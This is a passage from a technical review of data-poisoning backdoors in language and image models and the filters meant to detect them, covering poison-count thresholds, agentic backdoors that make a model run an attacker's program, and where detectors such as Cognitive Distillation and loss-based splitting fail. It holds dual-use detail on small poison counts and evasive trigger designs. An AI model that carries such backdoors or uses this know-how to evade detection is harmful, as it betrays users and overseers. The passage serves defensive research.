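The signal is strong here partly because code summarizers score low on ordinary functions. An image classifier that is right 92% of the time can gain at most 0.4 percentage points from a test set with 5% poison. A defender could also find these poisons more easily by counting repeated summaries, because at a poison rate of 5%, one training example in twenty has exactly the same summary. An attacker could avoid this with what Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi call a dynamic target, such as each function's original summary plus a claim that the code is safe.

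### A measure that defenders can't calculate

Retraining a model to test each setting takes a lot of compute, so researchers often judge a filter by its recall, the share of poisons it removes. Le and colleagues instead recommend negative predictive value, the share of the remaining examples that are clean. Across all their tests, negative predictive value had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the failure of the attack, compared with 0.31 for recall.

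Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so a defender can't use them to choose between settings on real data. They can save researchers time in experiments with planted poisons.

The advantage of negative predictive value may also be smaller than it seems. If ε is the poison rate, r the removal share and R the recall, it equals

1 − ε(1 − R)/(1 − r).

When ε and r are fixed, negative predictive value rises and falls with recall, so the two measures rank filters in the same order. Negative predictive value adds information mainly when filters are compared across different poison rates. At a poison rate of 1%, it is at least 98.9% after deleting 10% of the data, even if the filter finds no poison. Le and colleagues also report a large difference among attacks at 5% alone (0.57 against −0.05), although removal shares of 10% and 15% should barely change the order. They do not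 explain this result.

A cleaner data set didn't always mean a weaker attack. In the best settings with 15% removal at a 5% poison rate, poisons made up 0.17% of the remaining data for the fixed trigger and 0.33% for the adaptive one, yet the fixed trigger still worked 28% of the time and the adaptive one never did.

### A near-constant number of poisons

Le and colleagues' lowest poison rate, 1%, is very high for a large language model, which learns from billions of words of web text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training text.

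The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and some of the smaller models on half or twice as many. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents, 72 in total. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

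The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German after a trigger at least 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. According to a formula they fitted to the Llama results, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number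 of poisoned examples needed by only about three, though they caution that other formulas could fit as well.

The number of poisons a backdoor needs depends on how the developer trains the model. With 1,000 examples, the German backdoor needed 20 poisons at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. Further training on clean data also weakened some of the backdoors.

These results mean that a poison rate taken from one data set is misleading when applied to another. A defender who assumes 0.0035% poison because that was right for the 600-million-parameter model would overestimate the rate for the 13-billion-parameter model by a factor of about 20. A count, like the one in Tran and colleagues' original algorithm, would carry over better. But 250 is roughly the number of poisoned documents this attack needs to work, and an attacker might add more. If 100 poisoned documents can remain without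 causing harm, a filter must find 60% of them when there are 250, 90% when there are 1,000 and 99% when there are 10,000.

### How the number varies between attacks

Later studies support the view that the number of poisons matters in fine-tuning, but they report very different thresholds. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisons for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) tests a backdoor that makes a model call a software tool without the user's knowledge. In 161 runs on one model, the model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisons, even when they made up almost half of the data, but it commonly did from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in those runs, so they are weaker evidence about very large data sets.

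Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more complex backdoor. They poisoned the web text used to train models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make a model produce a command that would download and run the attacker's program. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced this command in at least one of 32 attempts at a task.

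With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested never produced the attacker's target output. With 2,500 in 100 billion tokens, the largest model produced it on 1.4% of tasks. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, the rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols and 92.7% when it was ordinary file paths containing a company's name.

These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, who tested a simpler behaviour and measured it before any such further training. They leave open whether the count or the share of poisoned documents matters for complex backdoors. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the attack worked on 20.8% of tasks for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but on only 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Dilution could explain the difference, but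 each figure comes from one run, and the attack's success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20% across three runs of the larger model with 0.1% poison.

The share of poison matters more for ordinary performance than for backdoors. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models predict clean text after training on corrupted data, and found that the loss grows roughly as a power of the poison rate. They did not test backdoors, and they used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do. If the pattern holds at very low rates, 250 poisoned documents become harder to detect from a model's general performance as the training set grows, while the backdoor remains about as strong.

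### What deleting 1% of a corpus costs

Deleting 10% or 15% of a language model's training text would be a large loss, but even 1% is hundreds or thousands of times the amount of poison in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The table assumes 250 poisoned documents and a perfect ranking, so the filter removes all of them.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poison share | Tokens deleted | Tokens deleted per poisoned document |
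|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 120 million | 480,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 400 million | 1.6 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1.4 billion | 5.6 million |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 2.6 billion | 10.4 million |

For the largest model, the filter deletes about 6,200 tokens for every poisoned token in the data. If the ranking is no better than chance, the filter removes two or three of the 250 poisoned documents and deletes about a billion tokens for each one it removes. For an attack as large as the biggest one Hu and colleagues tested, with 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, deleting 1% of the data discards only about 2,000 tokens per poisoned document.

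Some developers might accept losing 1% of their text, since web text is plentiful. Ranking the text so that nearly all the poisons fall in that 1% is harder. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because simpler attacks can succeed with very few poisons.

### What replaces a class in unlabelled text

Treating the whole corpus as one class, as the code studies do, makes such a ranking very difficult for spectral signatures. The poisons determine the direction of greatest variation only if the gap between the poisoned and clean means is at least roughly 1/√ε times the standard deviation of clean data in its most variable direction, where ε is the poison rate. That is about three standard deviations at a poison rate of 10% and ten at 1%, though a smaller gap is enough if clean data already vary a lot along the line between the means. If ordinary documents are as long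 as the poisoned ones, the mean of 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens would have to be about 790 standard deviations from the clean mean.

Dividing the corpus by topic would help only if the poisons shared a topic. Souly and colleagues started each poisoned document with text from a different ordinary document, and Hu and colleagues spread theirs over thousands of technical topics. Dividing by website may not work either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers could plant text through public discussion areas on web pages, so the poisons could be scattered across many otherwise harmless sites.

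A defender can also compare the suspect text with a separate collection of clean text. One filter in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) does this with public collections of instructions and answers. The reference collection takes the place of the class, and the defender must ensure that ordinary differences between the two collections aren't mistaken for poison.

Another option is to judge each document on its own. A filter that measures how predictable a text is would probably flag the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' poisons. Hu and colleagues' most effective poisons would be harder to catch, because they state the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software change.

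*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several anomaly detectors and a language model judge on 100 poisons mixed with 5,040 ordinary examples. The judge assessed each example for relevance, safety and privacy, among other things. Most of the filters found no poisons, and the best one missed more than half, even though the poison rate was almost 2%.

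## Detectors that set their cutoff from clean samples or from the scores

The code filters in the previous section always deleted a fixed share of the data, which amounts to assuming a poison rate. Some other detectors are said not to need one. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists how twelve earlier defenses decide which scores count as suspicious. Three, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE, rely on an assumed rate. Four, including SCAn, use clean data. The other five use a rule of thumb, which can also imply a rate. For example, one may treat the half of the data with the lowest loss as clean.

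### A cutoff from clean scores

In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) measure how much of an image a network needs to classify it. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, gives each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1 and replaces pixels that have low mask values with random colour. It searches for the smallest smooth mask that leaves the network's output almost unchanged, and the score is the sum of the mask values. A low score is suspicious because the network needs much of the animal to recognize a real deer, but only part of the trigger to label a poisoned truck "deer". This is true even of triggers that cover the whole image.

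The defender calculates the scores of some trusted clean images and flags every image that scores below

t = μ − γσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores. Huang and colleagues set γ to 1 and use clean images equal to 1% of the training set, or 500 for CIFAR-10.

Suppose 50,000 clean images have Gaussian scores with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. An attacker adds poisons whose scores have a standard deviation of 10. The mean of these scores is 50 in an attack that is easy to detect and 80 in one that is hard to detect.

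| γ | Cutoff | Clean images flagged | Poisons caught, easy attack | Poisons caught, hard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 7,933 (15.9%) | 99.9% | 50% |
| 2 | 60 | 1,138 (2.3%) | 84% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 40 | 67 (0.13%) | 16% | Under 0.01% |

The clean sample fixes the false-alarm rate, which is the same for both attacks and for any number of poisons. It doesn't control recall, because recall depends on the poisons' scores, and the sample contains no information about them. A defender who chooses γ = 2 to keep more clean images can't tell whether the filter misses a sixth of the poisons or nearly all of them.

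Huang and colleagues' results show the same pattern. The table gives figures for one network design, GoogLeNet, on CIFAR-10 test images, 5% of which carried a trigger.

| Trigger | Attack success | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 94.6% | 15.5% |
| Scattered pixels | 100% | 100% | 15.7% |
| Wave pattern | 94.2% | 88.2% | 15.0% |
| Blended cartoon | 99.2% | 37.6% | 15.5% |
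| Patch, after training on altered images with correct labels | 53.6% | 28.4% | 14.9% |

The false-alarm rate stays close to the 15.9% expected for Gaussian scores, while recall ranges from 28% to 100%. The method works better on training data than the last row suggests, since it ranked the poisons from that attack almost perfectly there. The blended cartoon was hard to detect in both settings. Across five network designs and eleven attacks, the false-alarm rate was between 11% and 17%, except for one attack, where it was 33% to 37%.

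The poison rate is hard to estimate from the number of flagged images. In the easy attack with γ = 1, the defender would flag about 8,430 images with 500 poisons and 7,933 with none. Applying the formula for the smallest rate that fits the data to the two flagged shares gives 0.99%, which is correct. But a false-alarm rate measured on 500 clean images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the poison rate.

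A later test found much less stable false-alarm rates. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, ran Cognitive Distillation against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten clean images per class. On average it caught 77% of the poisons and flagged 32% of the clean images, but the false-alarm rate ranged from zero to 80% across attacks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the masks of clean and poisoned images were too similar, which would explain low recall but shouldn't raise the false-alarm rate if the cutoff comes from clean scores. Sampling error is also too small to explain the range, since with 100 clean images and γ = 1 the rate should nearly always fall between about 11% and 22%. Those 100 images came from the test set and may have scored differently from clean training images, or the cutoff may have followed another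 rule.

A defender without clean images could calculate the mean and standard deviation from the suspect data instead, and Huang and colleagues suggest looking for scores well below the mean or median. The cutoff then depends on the poison rate. If 10% of all the images in the example are easy poisons, they lower the mean and widen the spread, which lowers the cutoff for γ = 1 from 80 to about 71. This does no harm here, but the detector would miss many more poisons if they scored around 75.

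The scores are more reliable than the cutoff. Huang and colleagues report an average AUC of 96% across all their training-set tests. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poison looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean image, so it measures the ranking without a cutoff. The AUC stayed high when they varied the poison rate from 1% to 10% of the training set, with slight drops for four attacks above 5%.

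To repair networks, however, they treated the 2.5% of images with the lowest scores as poisons and the 70% with the highest scores as clean, instead of using the clean cutoff. With 5% poison, even a perfect ranking would put only half of the poisons in the first group. Their repair method tolerates this because it needs only a sample of poisons to train the network to unlearn the backdoor, but a defender who only deleted those 2.5% would leave the other half in place.

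On a data set with no poison, the method with γ = 1 would still flag about 16% of the images. Huang and colleagues argue that low scores deserve attention even then, because they can reveal biases. In a collection of celebrity photographs, they found that blond hair and heavy makeup were the most over-represented attributes among the 0.5% of images with the lowest scores for a network that predicts gender. This helps someone auditing the data, but it also means that a low score isn't evidence of an attack.

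### Zero as a built-in cutoff

Pal and colleagues wanted a detector that needs neither clean data nor a cutoff chosen by the defender. They start from an earlier defense that multiplies an image's pixel values by each whole number from 2 to 12, caps them at the maximum brightness, and counts how often the network's prediction stays the same. The network can often still recognize a trigger after this brightening, while most ordinary objects wash out. But some triggers also wash out, and dark objects can remain recognizable. Against a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, the earlier defense had an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

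To correct this, Pal and colleagues look for a single mask that covers the effective part of the trigger and apply it to every image before brightening. They also darken the image slightly first, so that the trigger survives longer. The score of image i under mask m is

ℓᵢ(m) = (scales with the same prediction − scales with a different one) / 11.

It runs from −1 to 1. Finding the mask requires knowing which images are poisons, and finding the poisons requires the mask, so the method solves two linked problems. Let wᵢ be 1 if the method calls image i a poison and 0 if it calls it clean. The outer problem is to choose the labels w that minimize

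Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ) ℓᵢ(m*),

where the mask m* is the solution of the inner problem, which is to minimize

(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ Dᵢ(m) + λ‖m‖₁.

N is the number of images. Dᵢ(m) is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how much the network's output changes between the original image and its masked, brightened copies. The last term keeps the mask small. The inner problem therefore finds a small region that is enough to preserve the predictions for the suspected poisons.

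The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start with a mask that hides nothing.
2. Label every image with a positive score as a poison and every other image as clean.
3. Adjust the mask to fit the images labelled as poisons.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for four rounds in all on CIFAR-10.

The boundary is zero because the outer sum includes only the scores of images the method calls clean. The sum is therefore smallest when the method calls every image with a positive score a poison, however many there are. This separates the two groups only if, once the mask is right, poisons have positive scores and clean images have negative ones.

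In practice this is a majority vote. With eleven scales, the score is positive if at least six predictions stay the same, and it is never zero. The threshold is half the predictions because Pal and colleagues count a match as 1 and a mismatch as −1. If a mismatch counted as −3, an image would need at least nine matches for a positive score. The defender doesn't have to set a threshold because they already fixed it when they chose the values for a match and a mismatch.

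The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The poison rate is a share of the whole training set.

| Attack | Poisons caught at 10% | Clean images flagged at 10% | Poisons caught at 5% | Clean images flagged at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 15.6% | 100% | 16.6% |
| Blended pattern | 99.9% | 10.4% | 83.1% | 13.2% |
| Altered images with correct labels | 99.6% | 14.3% | 98.4% | 13.7% |
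| Universal perturbation | 99.0% | 15.1% | 85.9% | 16.3% |
| Reverse-engineered patch | 100% | 10.2% | 99.9% | 10.0% |
| Warped image | 87.9% | 11.3% | 99.9% | 10.1% |

Recall fell noticeably for two attacks when the rate halved, but rose for the warped images, where results varied a lot between runs. These rates are high for a single class, since 5,000 poisons under one CIFAR-10 label make up about half of that class. The only test at a much lower rate used the adaptive blended attack of Qi and colleagues at 0.3%, or about 150 images. The method caught 90% of the poisons and flagged 12% of the clean images, so a defender would delete about 6,000 clean images to remove 136 poisons. The AUC was only 0.58 against a style-transfer attack, for which Pal and colleagues don't give recall at the zero cutoff.

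The false alarms suggest a weakness that Pal and colleagues don't discuss. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, the method flagged at least 10% of the clean images in every test. On two data sets with 200 classes, it flagged between 0.3% and 0.6%. Both figures are close to the share of images in one class. A likely reason is that the mask hides most of a clean image, so the network receives nearly the same input each time and predicts the same default class. Every clean image that the network already assigned to that class would then pass the consistency test and be flagged.

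The accuracy after retraining is consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-10 it fell by six to nine percentage points, and losing one class entirely would lower it by about nine. On the larger data sets it hardly changed. By comparison, Tran and colleagues lost almost no accuracy after apparently deleting up to 15% of every class. Per-class accuracy would confirm or rule out the explanation, but Pal and colleagues report only overall accuracy.

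Catching most of the poisons also didn't always remove the backdoor. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, the method caught 93.5% of the blended-pattern poisons, but the attack still succeeded 89% of the time after retraining.

Pal and colleagues report no test on unpoisoned data. The method could classify a data set as clean only if no image passed the majority vote, which is unlikely. In their experiments, the original brightness test, with a similar threshold, flagged about 18% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so the first round would probably start with thousands of clean images wrongly flagged. The method would then fit a mask to these images as if they shared a trigger.

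### Activation gradients and a clean image from each class

Yuan and colleagues' own detector does not have to remove images from every class. It uses gradients, which describe how slight changes in a layer's activations would change the network's score for an image's label. Real deer and poisoned trucks can have similar activations because the network gives them the same label. But the network computes that label differently for each, so their gradients tend to point in different directions.

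For each class, the defender takes one clean image as a reference and measures the angle between its gradient and the gradient of every other image with the same label. The detector then finds the image farthest from the reference. It compares each image's similarity to the reference with its similarity to that farthest image, and combines the differences into a measure of spread, ρ, between 0 and 2. The gradients are more spread out in a poisoned class.

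To pick the target classes, the detector compares the spreads much as SCAn compares its scores, with the same threshold of about 7.39. It does this at every layer and uses the layer where one class stands out most. If this comparison identifies no target class, the detector flags any class whose ρ exceeds a fixed boundary of 0.3. This second test is for attacks that poison every class, which a comparison with the median can't detect.

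Within a flagged class, each image gets a closeness score

s = (1 − c_far) / [(1 − c_far) + (1 − c_ref)],

where c_ref and c_far are the cosines of the angles between its gradient and those of the reference and the farthest image. An image with c_ref = 0.2 and c_far = 0.99 scores about 0.01, and one with c_ref = 0.9 and c_far = 0.1 scores 0.9. The detector deletes images that score below 0.05, finds the new farthest image, and repeats.

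The method deletes images in rounds until the class is empty, because it can't tell during the process when the poisons are gone. It then compares each round's distribution of scores with the previous round's and chooses a stopping point where the difference has become small and stable. Everything deleted after that point goes back into the class. The number of deletions therefore depends on the data, though the method assumes that removing poisons changes the distribution more than removing unusual clean images does.

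With ten clean images per class, the detector caught 96.7% of the poisons on CIFAR-10 on average and flagged 0.17% of the clean images, or about 80 of 45,000. Most of these tests used 10% poison, and the attacks with correct labels used 5%. When poisons made up 0.5% of the training set, or 250 images, the detector still caught around 90% of them under most attacks, while SCAn and activation clustering caught almost none. One clean image per class was enough for recall above 90% in many cases, though more images brought the false alarms closer to zero.

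The clean images serve a different purpose here than in Cognitive Distillation. One image is enough to estimate the direction of a typical clean gradient, but not how much clean gradients vary. The fixed thresholds of 7.39, 0.3 and 0.05 set the limits on that variation. Yuan and colleagues varied the 0.05 threshold between 0.01 and 0.1, and found that recall was low and unstable at the bottom of the range but reached 100% as the threshold rose.

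On unpoisoned data, the detector deletes nothing if no class passes either of the first two tests. In the attacked CIFAR-10 networks, clean classes stayed below the 0.3 boundary. But the main detection experiments all use poisoned data, so they don't show how often the detector would flag a class in a clean data set. Searching every layer for the most extreme class makes a false alarm more likely. The 0.3 boundary may also need adjusting for other data, where clean classes could be more varied than those in CIFAR-10.

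### Repeatedly keeping the lowest-loss half

Loss-based detectors use the fact that networks often learn a backdoor faster than they learn ordinary images. When this happens, the poisons have unusually low loss after a few passes through the data, meaning the network already predicts their labels confidently. One such defense, Anti-Backdoor Learning, ranks the images by loss and flags a fixed share of them, starting from the lowest.

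In tests by Yuan and colleagues, that share made the defense delete about 5,000 of 50,000 images whether 5,000 or 2,500 were poisoned. With 5,000 small-patch poisons, it caught 89.7% of them and flagged 1.1% of the clean images. With 2,500 wave-pattern poisons, it caught 90.8% but flagged 5.8% of the clean images, so more than half of the deleted images were clean. The defender was in effect assuming 10% poison both times, and would delete 5,000 clean images from a dataset with no poison.

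*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) instead keeps the half of the data with the lowest loss, then repeats the split on the half it kept, so poison makes up a growing share. The table shows how this would work with 500 poisons and 50,000 clean images. In the perfect case every poison stays in the lower-loss half while there is room, and in the imperfect case each split loses 10% of the remaining poisons.

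| Splits | Images left | Poison share, perfect splits | Poison share, imperfect splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,500 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 12,625 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 3,156 | 15.8% | 10.4% |
| 6 | 789 | 63% | 34% |
| 7 | 394 | 100% | 61% |

Only 394 images remain after the seventh split, so it discards at least 106 poisons even if the ranking is perfect. A defender who wants to delete all the poisons should therefore stop after six splits, but with 125 poisons they should stop after eight. Fixing the number of splits therefore assumes a poison rate. To avoid that assumption, the procedure needs some other sign that the remaining images are mostly poison.

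A defender could check the mix of labels for signs of poison. If the poisons share a target class, six perfect splits would raise that label's share of the remaining images from about 11% to about 67%, assuming the surviving clean images are spread evenly over the classes. But some classes are easier to learn than others, so one label could also dominate in clean data. Splitting always leaves some group with the lowest loss, and without poison that group consists of easy, typical images, so the defender still needs a test that can reject the final group.

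Splitting also can't help if the network learns the backdoor slowly. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Anti-Backdoor Learning caught less than 1% of the poisons in three of the twelve attacks, including the adaptive blended attack. If the poisons don't have low loss at the start, repeated splits discard them and leave a set with a higher share of clean images.

### The poison rate hidden in a neighbourhood size

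Local outlier detection compares each example with its nearest neighbours rather than with its class, so it suits models trained on captioned images, which have no class labels. The defender chooses k, the number of neighbours. A simple score is the distance to the kth nearest neighbour, which is large for examples in sparse regions.

This works only if there are too few poisons to make up all k of a poison's nearest neighbours. Suppose the defender searches for neighbours among 2,000 examples and sets k to 16. A clean example's 16th-nearest neighbour is typically at a distance of 1. The poisons form a group, 0.1 apart from one another and 3 from the nearest clean examples.

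| Poisons among the 2,000 | Poison rate | Distance from a poison to its 16th neighbour | Distance from a clean example to its 16th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | At least 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5% | At least 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 1% | About 0.1 | 1 |
| 200 | 10% | About 0.1 | 1 |

With up to 16 poisons, each one has at most 15 others nearby, so its 16th neighbour is a clean example far away. With 17 or more, that neighbour can be another poison, in which case the poisons have the smallest distances in the data and look like the most ordinary examples. By choosing k = 16, the defender has assumed that at most 16 of the 2,000 examples, or 0.8%, are poison.

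In a 2025 test on image-text models, the AUC of one local outlier score fell to 0.0 when the poison rate reached 10%, compared with 0.5 for random scores. An AUC of zero means that essentially every poisoned example looked less suspicious than every clean one, so a defender who deleted the highest scores would remove only clean data. The score still separates the two groups, but the defender would have to know roughly how much poison there is to decide whether to delete the highest or lowest scores.

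Some local scores take the ratio of an example's distance to the same distance for its neighbours. When a poison's neighbours are all poisons with similar spacing, this ratio is close to 1, as it is for a typical clean example. Such a score would tend towards chance at separating poisons from clean examples, rather than ranking the poisons as cleaner.

Raising k lets the method handle more poisons, but it can also make the method mistake rare genuine examples for poison. With k = 200, a tight group of 150 captioned photographs of an unusual bird would look as isolated as a group of 150 poisons. If k stays the same, the method can handle only a lower poison rate in a larger collection, because the same percentage then means more poisons near one another. At k = 16, the limit falls from 0.8% with 2,000 examples to 0.08% with 20,000.

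Even in unpoisoned data, some examples score highest, usually rare or badly captioned ones. No score naturally separates poisoned from clean examples, so the defender has to set a cutoff as well as a neighbourhood size.
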